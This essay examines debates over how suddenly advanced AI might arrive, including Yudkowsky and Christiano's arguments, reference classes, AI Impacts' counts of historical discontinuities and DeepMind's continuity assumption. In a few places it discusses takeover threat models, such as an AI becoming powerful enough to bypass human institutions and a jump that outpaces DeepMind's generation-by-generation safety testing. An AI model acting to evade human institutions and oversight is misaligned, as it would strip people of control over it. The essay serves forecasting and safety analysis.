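People who choose the same analogue can still draw different lessons from it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues against the claim that training will produce something inside an AI that improves faster than the training process itself, just as evolution slowly built brains that then learned much faster than evolution could. That argument depends on an analogy between evolution and training, whereas Yudkowsky's point about what designs are possible does not.

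The nuclear pile, an early reactor, is an example of a threshold. Splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, then after n generations

$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

neutrons remain from an initial N₀. With k = 0.999, ten thousand generations reduce the number by a factor of about 22,000. With k = 1.001, they increase it by about the same factor. Yudkowsky remarked that there had indeed been an almost critical pile before the first critical one, about an hour before. If AI self-improvement works this way, the existence of a slightly worse predecessor is no comfort.

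The formula shows that gradual changes in a cause can produce abrupt changes in an effect, but not where AI's threshold is or whether crossing it matters immediately. Christiano thought that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could improve itself with a little engineering work, but far too slowly to matter. He cared about the threshold at which AI improves itself faster than people improve it, and he expected AI to reach that point at roughly the pace of human research and then accelerate. Nuclear electricity is a slower comparison from the same technology as the bomb, since the first pile produced almost no useful power and commercial nuclear electricity was more than a decade away.

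Whether the atomic bomb broke with earlier trends depends on the measure. One bomb was vastly more destructive than any before it. Yudkowsky remarked sarcastically that the right graph could make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano answered that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other, but that the project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He said its improvement in destruction per dollar was large but "not totally insane".

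Yudkowsky and Christiano both used the Wright Flyer to support their views. Yudkowsky argued that earlier machines didn't fly and then one did, which nobody could have predicted from trends in travel. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and by then many people were working on aircraft. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster in the conversations, explained that Christiano expected steady progress in things many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, whereas hardly anyone had been trying to improve the height of powered flights.

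### Ordinary technologies

Christiano used a broad reference class. He said he expected AI to be like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons.

Christiano argued that improving a technology generally takes a lot of work, and that the technologies with the biggest payoffs attract the most people. A small team with a clever idea can transform a neglected field, but it will struggle to do so in one where thousands of people have already tried the obvious ideas. Christiano expected AI to be extremely crowded by the time it could transform the world, so he expected fewer and smaller jumps as the field grew.

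Yudkowsky thought "Takeoff speeds" had assumed its conclusion by treating smooth progress as the default and finding reasons to set aside each exception, without defending its choice of the industries that made smoothness seem normal. He asked readers to imagine an essay that took fast takeoff as the default and picked apart the arguments for a slow one. As modern counterexamples to smooth progress, he pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas is worth a tenth as much. New businesses and inventions that took off from almost nothing would make a plausible rival reference class, and would favor fast takeoff.

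### Two versions of ordinary history

Christiano first said that his analogues were many technologies and Yudkowsky's was one, but added that Yudkowsky probably saw things differently. Yudkowsky probably thought that AI would also be like all the historical technologies, so takeoff would be fast, and that only someone who picked a strange thing to extrapolate would expect it to be slow. Christiano suggested that they reconcile their views about past technologies before trying to bet on future ones.

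Christiano and Yudkowsky found few questions on which they clearly expected different outcomes, apart from a later forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but Yudkowsky worried that they would both look up the trend and forecast from it, since each thought his own theory fitted the ordinary world. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of AI benchmarks would rise above trend, but Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break from the trend.

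Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree even on the past, including how quickly Go programs had improved. Christiano measured their strength in stones, the handicap that players use to even up a game. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and by this measure he estimated that AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's champion-beating AlphaGo, was five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back for a unit that made the result seem predictable, and said the obvious measure was Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, he found that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above a 2012 program. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing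 for better hardware and inflated ratings, he revised this to about ten years.

Both men were discussing the same program, and neither was hiding anything. But if a discontinuity must equal at least ten years of progress, AlphaZero clearly falls short by Christiano's first estimate and just about qualifies by his last.

It was also unclear whether Yudkowsky was arguing that AI would follow the usual pattern of technological history or be an exception to it. At one point he said he expected advanced AI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to differ from coal, nuclear weapons or biology. Christiano asked whether he meant that big jumps happen all the time in comparable places or that AI would be unusually jumpy. Yudkowsky did not answer directly. The history of technology would be evidence for his view if he meant the first, but mostly irrelevant if he meant the second.

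### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's objections to arguments from history go back at least to a 2005 mailing-list debate with Hanson. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. Hanson replied that a determined person can bias any analysis, and that comparisons can be useful even when the cases don't match perfectly. He suggested taking every prediction of a supposedly unprecedented event and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky called this class biased too, because Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that even after choosing a class, the forecaster would have to decide which instances were relevant, and would recall the successes or failures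 that supported the thesis. This is very close to the forking-paths argument that Gelman and Loken made eight years later.

Yudkowsky later called the problem "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its own reference class and no rule decides between them. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives three choices of class for a coming intelligence explosion. A commenter on LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with economic growth modes. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would group it with the origin of life and the shift from evolutionary design to human design. The first class predicts that nothing will happen, the second that the whole economy will accelerate, and the third that one AI will take off suddenly. Whichever happened, the supporters of that class could say afterwards that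 they had picked the right one.

Hanson warned that people would make excuses for why the next transition was an exception, and that much of this reasoning came from a wish to show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky accused him of using the outside view to discourage further argument. Hanson thought this unfair, since he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's other arguments. When Yudkowsky said he would rather discuss specific mechanisms, another reader made a similar charge against him, suggesting that one way to win at reference class tennis is to declare that your subject belongs to the class of things best understood without reference classes.

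In 2021, Yudkowsky expected readers to think Christiano was playing reference class tennis as Hanson had, this time with bridges as the reference class. Christiano acknowledged that his comparisons must feel that way to Yudkowsky, but said he saw no other method that would give the boring, correct forecast for batteries, solar panels and microscopes year after year.

### Whether bridges are relevant to AI

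Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a more basic objection. Suppose there is an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about computation, and Bensinger saw no reason why bridges would be longer or ships larger in a universe where it exists than in one where it doesn't. So he could not see how a long list of gradual improvements in bridges and ships could make the algorithm very unlikely.

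He gave the example of someone in 1800 who learns from an alien that new physics will one day allow a single bomb to destroy a city. To estimate how powerful the bomb could be, this person should think about the physics, even with great uncertainty. The record of boat and building sizes would be almost useless. Yudkowsky agreed and imagined an observer at the dawn of humanity trying to predict space travel from how high various animals could fly.

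Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely shared Christiano's view, replied that the history of innovation shows how much progress depends on a few big ideas. If a few ideas usually accounted for most of a field's progress, the record would contain many large jumps. Instead, thousands of people making small contributions have mostly produced fairly steady progress, including in computer science. Shulman expected AI to accelerate wildly once it could improve itself, but he thought it would take a second, separate miracle for one algorithm to produce an unprecedented jump at exactly that time.

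Cotra replied that, as she understood it, the research on past technologies was meant to estimate how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when many people are already working hard on it. On that reading, bridges need to resemble AI only in having many people already working hard on them. This is a usable rule for choosing metrics, though how well AI Impacts' data fit it depends on which metrics the researchers included.

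Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, took positions in between. Ngo found it fairly convincing that physics and intelligence have little to do with each other, but thought that history could still show how rare great leaps of insight are and how often people exaggerate the novelty of new inventions. Shah argued that if rapid impact is rare in field after field, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He would start with a probability of about 5% and change it if he learned something about AI comparable to the discovery of new physics. Bensinger accepted the form of this argument but doubted that it was very strong.

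The estimate for AI depends heavily on that shared reason. Suppose that either 5% or 30% of technologies jump, and that the two rates are initially equally likely, so AI has a 17.5% chance of jumping. A survey of 20 technologies then finds one jump, which is about 55 times as likely at the lower rate. If AI certainly has the same rate as the other technologies, its chance of a jump falls to about 5%. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it does, and otherwise the 17.5% stands, its chance falls only to 15%. Surveying more bridges wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about whether evidence from bridges applies to AI.

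Bensinger's objection is strongest when the question is how powerful a new kind of system would be once someone had built it. But Shulman and Cotra were mostly asking whether a small group is likely to find such a system before many others have built weaker versions. Bridges are a little informative about this second question, because the answer depends partly on how people search for improvements. They are more informative if the group that builds advanced AI is working in a crowded part of the field, and Yudkowsky thought it might not be.

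### Electricity and "normal technology"

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor chose general-purpose technologies as their reference class. These technologies, such as electricity, computers and the internet, spread through the whole economy. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over decades too, even if AI methods improve quickly, because organisations, laws and working habits take time to change.

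This argument is about effects on the world, so a sudden jump in capability wouldn't refute it. A critic could choose different analogues, such as software that runs on machines people already own, which needs no new factories and can reach users within days, or wartime technologies, where a government pays to remove the obstacles. The label "general-purpose technology" also involves some hindsight, since people usually apply it to inventions that have already spread through many industries.

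Yudkowsky accepts much of the evidence about slow adoption but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from greatly increasing economic output for years, so he expected growth statistics to look normal until an AI became powerful enough to bypass human institutions. The history of electricity cannot settle this disagreement, because electrification depended on the cooperation of factory owners, whereas the AI Yudkowsky describes could act without such cooperation.

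### Which choices follow from a theory

A choice of analogues is more likely to be principled than convenient if someone else could draw up the same list from the author's stated reason, without knowing how the cases turned out, and if the author keeps the cases that weaken the argument.

Hanson chose his analogues fairly well, because he used every growth mode he could identify, and the idea of a mode doesn't by itself imply that the next one will be fast. But he identified the modes by fitting curves to the same record he then used to forecast, and the size of the next speed-up he predicts is sensitive to choices that his theory doesn't settle.

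Christiano's theory gives a clearer rule. Jumps should be common in neglected fields and rare in crowded, valuable ones, and anyone could sort technologies this way before looking at their histories. The conversations included something like a test of the rule. Christiano had explained it in September 2021, and in November Yudkowsky raised EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play. By one estimate it was about four times as efficient as its predecessor, and Yudkowsky thought it might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano answered that few people had been working on that benchmark, and guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four and two times. He had therefore stated the rule in advance, but judged this benchmark neglected only after Yudkowsky raised the case.

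Christiano predicted that Yudkowsky would point to abilities nobody had been measuring, that he himself would answer that they weren't valuable, and that Yudkowsky would complain that he was making up the trend in retrospect. To prevent this dispute, someone would have to decide before seeing the results how crowded a field is and which metrics matter in it.

Yudkowsky's use of human evolution also follows from a theory. Humans are the obvious case of general intelligence appearing, and would be even if they had emerged slowly. His choice is harder to justify when he groups humans with other cases. He said that natural selection, humans and advanced AI obviously belong together, though he thought the differences were too large and the data too scarce for a proper outside view. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus* and present-day AI were not in the set. Adding them would turn a few dramatic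 transitions into a longer series with many small steps, so Yudkowsky has to use his theory to explain why they don't belong.

Yudkowsky's other examples, including a nuclear pile, the Wright Flyer, Bitcoin and Amazon, seem to have little in common except their suddenness. He also argued against gradualism in general by citing Steve Jobs, who supposedly couldn't find a successor 90% as good as himself. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was remembering a conversation. "Takeoff speeds" did ask for examples of sudden breakthroughs, and the nuclear pile alone disproves the claim that a slightly worse predecessor always has only slightly less impact. But neither examples chosen for their suddenness nor a list of industries that progressed smoothly can show how common sudden breakthroughs are.

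Narayanan and Kapoor also state a mechanism, which would apply to any technology that requires people to reorganise their work. It supports their forecast for offices and factories better than it supports a forecast about AI research, where the people adopting the technology also build it.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI had transformed the economy might distinguish the two views. Christiano gave about a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 65% chance that a proof would come before the end of the world if advanced AI was a long way off, and a 40% chance if it was within about five years. He thought such rapid growth was unlikely to come first.

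In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. World growth is nowhere near 7%. If the proof counts as automated, and if Yudkowsky's figures can stand in for his probability of this outcome, he had given it between 1.2 and 2 times the probability Christiano had. Someone who had been evenly divided between them should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of between 55% and 66%. Christiano had also said that a proof would not surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to arrive fairly late.

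Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the hypothesis the problem that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but is made by a process that could soon produce something deadly. In 2021 he had been more cautious, warning that the problem might turn out to be unusually easy for machine-learning methods still far from general intelligence. Williams raises a similar possibility, that the ability to solve it does not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

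Chess would be a rival analogue to the uranium. For decades people treated it as a test of machine intelligence, but the methods IBM's Deep Blue used to beat the world champion in 1997 turned out to be of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything that can be reliably tested, including improvements to AI itself. If he is right, chess is a poor comparison.

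## How counts of past discontinuities depend on the counting rules

Christiano and Yudkowsky each argued from examples they already had in mind. A count of past jumps should be harder to skew toward a conclusion, because it also records the cases where nothing sudden happened. The research group AI Impacts attempted such a count in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. Google DeepMind cites this work, by Grace and colleagues, in support of its continuity assumption. Depending on how one counts, the investigation's data can put the chance of a large jump at well under 1% or at about a third.

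### From ninety suggestions to ten events

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. These came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, private conversations, a bounty for good examples, and a Google Images search for graphs with sudden rises (AI Impacts, 2019). About fifty never got a full investigation. The published results cover 21 case studies, such as ship size and cotton gins. For each case study, the researchers chose one or more metrics, strongly preferring those that had data, which produced 38 trends.

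For each trend, a researcher judged what the past rate of progress had been. It could be a straight line, an exponential, or several periods with different rates. For a straight line rising at r units a year, the size of a jump from y₀ in year t₀ to y₁ in year t₁ is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

In AI Impacts' example, a metric has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a record that stands still for a century and then catches up to the trend all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

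AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains that she used her own judgement to decide whether each jump was also robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. When a record is noisy or has few data points, a new point can be a hundred years ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

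The researchers found 88 substantial jumps from 63 events. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures.

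The share of trends with at least one jump depends on which jumps count:

| Definition of a jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Any jump of ten years or more | 20 | 53% |
| Robust, ten years or more | 16 | 42% |
| A hundred years or more | 15 | 39% |
| Robust, a hundred years or more | 12 | 32% |

AI Impacts warns against reading any of these figures as the rate of discontinuities in technology generally. It selected cases without a formal procedure and deliberately looked for ones that seemed discontinuous. It says the figures are at best a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

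The figures may not be a true upper bound, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. They also seem to have been poor at predicting where jumps would occur. Grace reports that many suggested discontinuities turned out to be smooth, while others appeared where nobody had expected them. Penicillin, for example, produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. If the researchers were poor at spotting jumps in advance, their selection inflated the figures less than it would otherwise have done. Grace concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She expected the data to contain many small errors, but said she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

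### Which curve to extend

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleships from the seventeenth century to the 1870s. If the underlying trend was a straight line until 1804 and an exponential afterwards, there were eleven jumps of ten years or more. The biggest, worth 77 years, came in 1860 with the iron-hulled Warrior. But the researchers noticed that the data also fit a hyperbola,

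$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

where c and d are constants. Measured against this curve, the record contains no jumps of ten years at all.

Part of the difference is automatic, because a hyperbola gets steeper until it reaches infinity at a definite date, here about 1869. The curve predicts ships of every size by then, so no ship can be further ahead of the trend than the number of years left. From 1859 onwards that was ten years or less, which removes four of the eleven jumps however large the Navy's ships were. The other seven disappear because the curve fits the earlier ships more closely.

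The Great Eastern, a civilian ship launched in 1858, shows the same effect. It was several times larger than any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of civilian ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Navy's ships. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, which was the largest lead possible under that trend.

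Neither curve is clearly right. Exponential progress is much more common in technology, but the hyperbola fits these ships better. Someone who trusted the hyperbola in 1858 would have expected arbitrarily large ships within 11 years, but nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years. People who study economic history face a similar choice between separate growth modes and one accelerating curve.

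The Great Eastern produced both of the large, robust jumps in ship size, one in tonnage and one in weight. The hyperbola reduces them to 11 and 13 years, so the number of trends with a large, robust jump would fall from 12 of 38 (32%) to 10 (26%).

Fitting the past trend more closely can also add jumps to the count. Land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more if we fit one straight line to the whole history, but they contain four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, if we divide the history into several periods and fit a line to each.

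### What to measure

For nuclear weapons, the choice of trend curve matters much less than the choice of metric. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the first bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram. Fitting a straight line instead, or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years.

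Measured by cost instead, the first nuclear bombs may not have been an improvement at all. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, while the first nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 including development. The evidence is weak, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive and not the rest of a conventional bomb, and there are too few earlier prices to establish a trend. An American plan for 3,000 warheads decades later works out at very roughly $400 per equivalent ton, so nuclear weapons did eventually become cheap.

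Both metrics are meaningful. Energy per kilogram determined whether one aircraft could destroy a city, and cost is closer to the destruction per dollar that Christiano discussed.

Some metrics practically guarantee a jump. The Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Aircraft then became much faster, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When that happened in 1919, the record reflected years of improvement all at once. AI Impacts counts the flight as a 351-year jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Airspeed records contain only one jump between 1903 and 1976, of 19 years.

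AI Impacts measured how quickly a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic, and found that the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But that cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and Grace notes that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. If AI Impacts had used a message longer than that, the first cable would not have counted as a discontinuity.

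Measuring jumps in years also makes the standard much easier to meet in slow fields than in fast ones. Before 1945, explosives had become about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years. At that rate, a century of progress is a 15% improvement. By contrast, DeepMind's plan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI systems grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Ten years of progress at that rate is a millionfold increase, and a century is a factor of about 10⁶⁰. A developer that suddenly used ten thousand times as much computing power as anyone before would be less than seven years ahead of the trend, which wouldn't meet even the ten-year threshold. A low count of jumps in a fast-moving field may therefore mean only that the threshold was very high.

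### Per year, per record or per trend

Suppose we settle on large, robust jumps and want to know how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts reports their frequency in several units, each of which suggests a different answer:

| Unit | Frequency | Applied to AI | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.1% per year of a trend | Ten years | 1% |
| Data point | 1.4% of new data points | Twenty new data points | 25% |
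| Progress | 14% of all progress in a trend | Passing one particular level of ability | 14% |
| Trend | 32% of trends | The whole history of a trend | 32% |

The first two chances come from treating each year or data point as an independent draw:

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.986^{20} \approx 25\%$$

If AI sets two new records a year, twenty data points and ten years cover the same period. The estimates differ so much because the older trends moved slowly. Rates of 1.4% per data point and 0.1% per year imply, very roughly, one new data point every 14 years. At that pace, a typical trend in the collection would take about 280 years to produce twenty data points.

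Counting by data point makes sense if every new attempt has some chance of being a breakthrough. But it could exaggerate the risk in AI, since developers who release systems often may take smaller steps each time. Counting by year would be better if jumps depended on something that changes slowly, such as basic science. The 14% instead measures how likely a particular level of ability is to fall inside a jump. This is close to asking whether AI will pass human level suddenly, but applying the figure to that question assumes that human level is no more likely than any other to fall inside a jump.

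The yearly rate also depends on how we average. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and took the mean, which gave 0.1%. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years across all the trends gives only about 0.02%, or a 0.2% chance over ten years. This combined rate is lower because a few trends go back thousands of years. For example, if one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has one in 10,000 years, the mean of their rates is about 0.5% a year, but the combined rate is 0.02%.

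Most of those early years contained little recorded progress, so we might prefer to start later. Of the 14 large, robust jumps, only the three from the Pyramid of Djoser came before 1800. Many trends lack data for some of the years from 1800 to 2020, but even if all 38 had data for every year, the other 11 jumps would give a rate of 0.13% a year. Starting in 1800 therefore raises the combined rate at least sixfold.

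We could also count case studies instead of trends, since several trends can describe the same thing. For example, Djoser's three jumps are in three slightly different measures of the tallest structure. Nine of the 21 case studies (43%) contain a large, robust jump. But three of those nine are about the speed of carrying passengers, messages or weapons across the Atlantic. Combining those three into one lowers the share to 7 of 19 (37%).

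### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

None of these adjustments removes the problem that AI Impacts went looking for jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid it by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list served as his sampling frame, a set of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. Its editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities, though they may have favored famous inventions or those from English-speaking countries.

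Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a base rate of 24% across the 50 technologies. The 12 include aviation, printing, radar and aluminium, and also the transistor, which he had marked only as a "maybe".

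This approach covers technologies that lack good data, but it relies on one person's quick impressions. Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He also guessed that only a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps, which would leave 4 out of 50, or 8%. But he thought the robustness test was too strict, because it excludes real jumps that were poorly recorded. For example, AI Impacts does not count the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

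Sempere's yearly rate depends heavily on the date he counts from. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, which gives a rate of about 0.1% a year. That average includes technologies such as aviation and aluminium, which have very long prehistories. He then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, which he converted into a rate of about 1% a year.

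The 1% applies only to a technology that will eventually have a big discontinuity, because the average excludes the 38 technologies that had none. To estimate a rate for all the technologies, we can count the full 270 years since 1750 for each of those 38 and add the 969 years that the others waited. That gives 11 discontinuities in about 11,200 years, or 0.1% a year. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since some technologies are less than 270 years old. Sempere also arrived at about 0.1%, by multiplying his 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust discontinuity.

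For AI he raised these figures to a 30% chance of such a discontinuity, at 2% a year if there is one. This adjustment tripled the probability he had obtained from the list. He said he had not made it in a principled way and might change the numbers after more thought.

### How the two counts fit together

A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different stages of a selection process. AI Impacts started with suggestions from all of technology, researched them briefly to find the most promising, collected data on those, and then picked out the jumps that were large and robust. Its 32% is the share of promising cases that turned out to have such a jump. Sempere had roughly estimated how many technologies would count as promising.

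If so, we should multiply the two figures, 24% and 32%, which gives about 8%, the same as Sempere's stricter estimate. But this agreement is weak evidence, because Sempere assumed that a third of his cases would pass, and a third is almost the same as 32%.

AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, which allows a small check. Sempere had rated seven of them as big discontinuities and the other as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three. Ignoring the doubtful case, the researcher put the share at 42%, which suggested that 32% was too low. But even if the seven were a random sample, three out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Sempere replied that he would often expect two or three jumps among eight technologies if the true rate were 32%, so he took the result only as a sign that he was roughly right.

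The researcher also pointed out that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover a whole field, while others, such as condoms, are much narrower. A broad field contains many technologies, so it has more chances for a discontinuity. The rate for a single technology would therefore be lower, although AI may be better understood as a broad field. When Sempere divided his list this way, 24% of the entries in each group had big discontinuities. Medium ones were more common among the broad fields, at 29% compared with 10% for the narrow entries.

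Rohin Shah thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field would have a big discontinuity at some point in its history. He put the chance for AI far lower, partly because the question was about a jump specifically near human level, and partly because many people had been working on AI for decades. Of the twelve big discontinuities, he set aside aviation, spaceflight and a method of copying DNA because progress had started from nothing, and the car because hardly anyone had yet been trying to speed up its production. Only printing, rockets and aluminium seemed to him plausible precedents for a jump in AI, and he had reservations about each.

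Three out of 50 is 6%, a quarter of Sempere's figure from the same list. Shah's reasons are sensible and mostly follow from his view that jumps are rare where many people are trying to make progress. But he reviewed only the technologies that Sempere had classed as big discontinuities, so his review could lower the rate but not raise it. Reviewing the other 38 might have added some. Another reader, for instance, suggested the invention of public-key cryptography in the 1970s, which lets strangers communicate securely over a monitored channel. Sempere had listed cryptography as having a medium discontinuity because of a different invention.

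### DeepMind's use of the record

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues, as Christiano does, that jumps should be rare in crowded fields, which it calls "highly optimized domains". This is a narrower claim than that jumps are rare in technology generally. The paper adds that a large research effort splits into many smaller problems. If all of them have to be solved, the remaining problems limit the effect of a breakthrough on one. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and unusually good and bad results tend to cancel out.

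The cancelling out depends on how independent the contributions are. Suppose that total progress is the average of n streams of research, each with variance σ², and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right)$$

With 100 independent streams, the standard deviation is a tenth of what it would be for one. If the correlation between streams is 0.3, it is 55% of the single-stream value, and adding more streams barely reduces it. DeepMind expects the streams to be "at least partially decorrelated". A new training method that improved every ability at once would make them highly correlated. In its plan, DeepMind accepts that a radically different method could bring a jump, but considers this unlikely.

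The argument about bottlenecks also has a weakness, because removing a bottleneck can release many earlier improvements at once. In transatlantic flight, range was the bottleneck, and aircraft had been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough. DeepMind discusses thresholds like this but again relies on the base rate, expecting them to have little effect because jumps are rare in other fields that also have thresholds.

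DeepMind cites two works by AI Impacts on the base rate. The investigation of 38 trends supplies the examples of century-long jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in February 2018, supplies the conclusion that the rate is low. It calls the base rate "extremely low", but mentions only about five verified examples of jumps worth more than ten years and says that the investigation is unfinished. AI Impacts last updated it in May 2020 without changing these statements, although Grace had announced the results for the 38 trends the month before. By then the investigation had found 15 events with robust jumps of at least ten years, and Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

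The investigation also does not test whether effort makes jumps rarer. DeepMind describes it as a search among metrics that people were trying to improve. AI Impacts did want to exclude metrics that nobody cared about, but it classified 24 of its 38 metrics as features, meaning that they were desirable but not the main purpose of the work. The height reached by a shell from the Paris Gun, for example, was surely not what its designers most wanted to maximise. Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions she hoped someone would answer later.

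The case of nuclear weapons gives some support to DeepMind's view. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. Cost-effectiveness would be such a metric, and the bomb produced no clear jump in it. AI Impacts similarly argues that if guns became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach it. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. This is economically plausible, but AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports the idea, and one case with poor cost data can't establish a general rule.

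DeepMind needs progress to be continuous relative to inputs, but AI Impacts measured jumps relative to time. The Manhattan Project presumably cost far more than any earlier research on explosives, so some of the jump in explosive power came from a jump in spending. Adjusting for such surges would probably reduce the number of discontinuities, which may help DeepMind's case. Nobody has recalculated the 38 trends this way, so there is no base rate for the kind of jump that DeepMind assumes won't happen.

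DeepMind also says that it would count a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity, though she had not checked this carefully. If she is right, some of the jumps began a period of faster progress, which a count of single steps does not capture.

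The data do support the weaker claim that jumps worth a century of progress are uncommon. Even among trends that people picked because they looked abrupt, about 99 in 100 new data points were not large, robust jumps. As a rough illustration, if selection inflated the rate for data points as much as it may have inflated the rate for trends, from 8% to 32%, the corrected rate would be about 0.35% per data point, or 7% over twenty data points.

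But a much smaller jump could defeat DeepMind's plan, which depends on testing safety methods on each generation of AI before the next one arrives. When DeepMind published the plan in 2025, it thought developers could plausibly build powerful AI by 2030. A single jump worth five years of progress could have skipped all the generations in between, and AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity.

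## Committing to a reference class in advance

AI Impacts drew its trend lines and judged which jumps were robust while looking at the data, and other defensible choices would have produced other base rates. One remedy is preregistration, in which a researcher records the hypothesis, the cases to include, the measure and the analysis in a dated public registry before seeing any results. In Gelman and Loken's terms, this replaces a test whose form depends on the data with one chosen in advance from a set of possible tests. The researcher can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which findings came from the plan.

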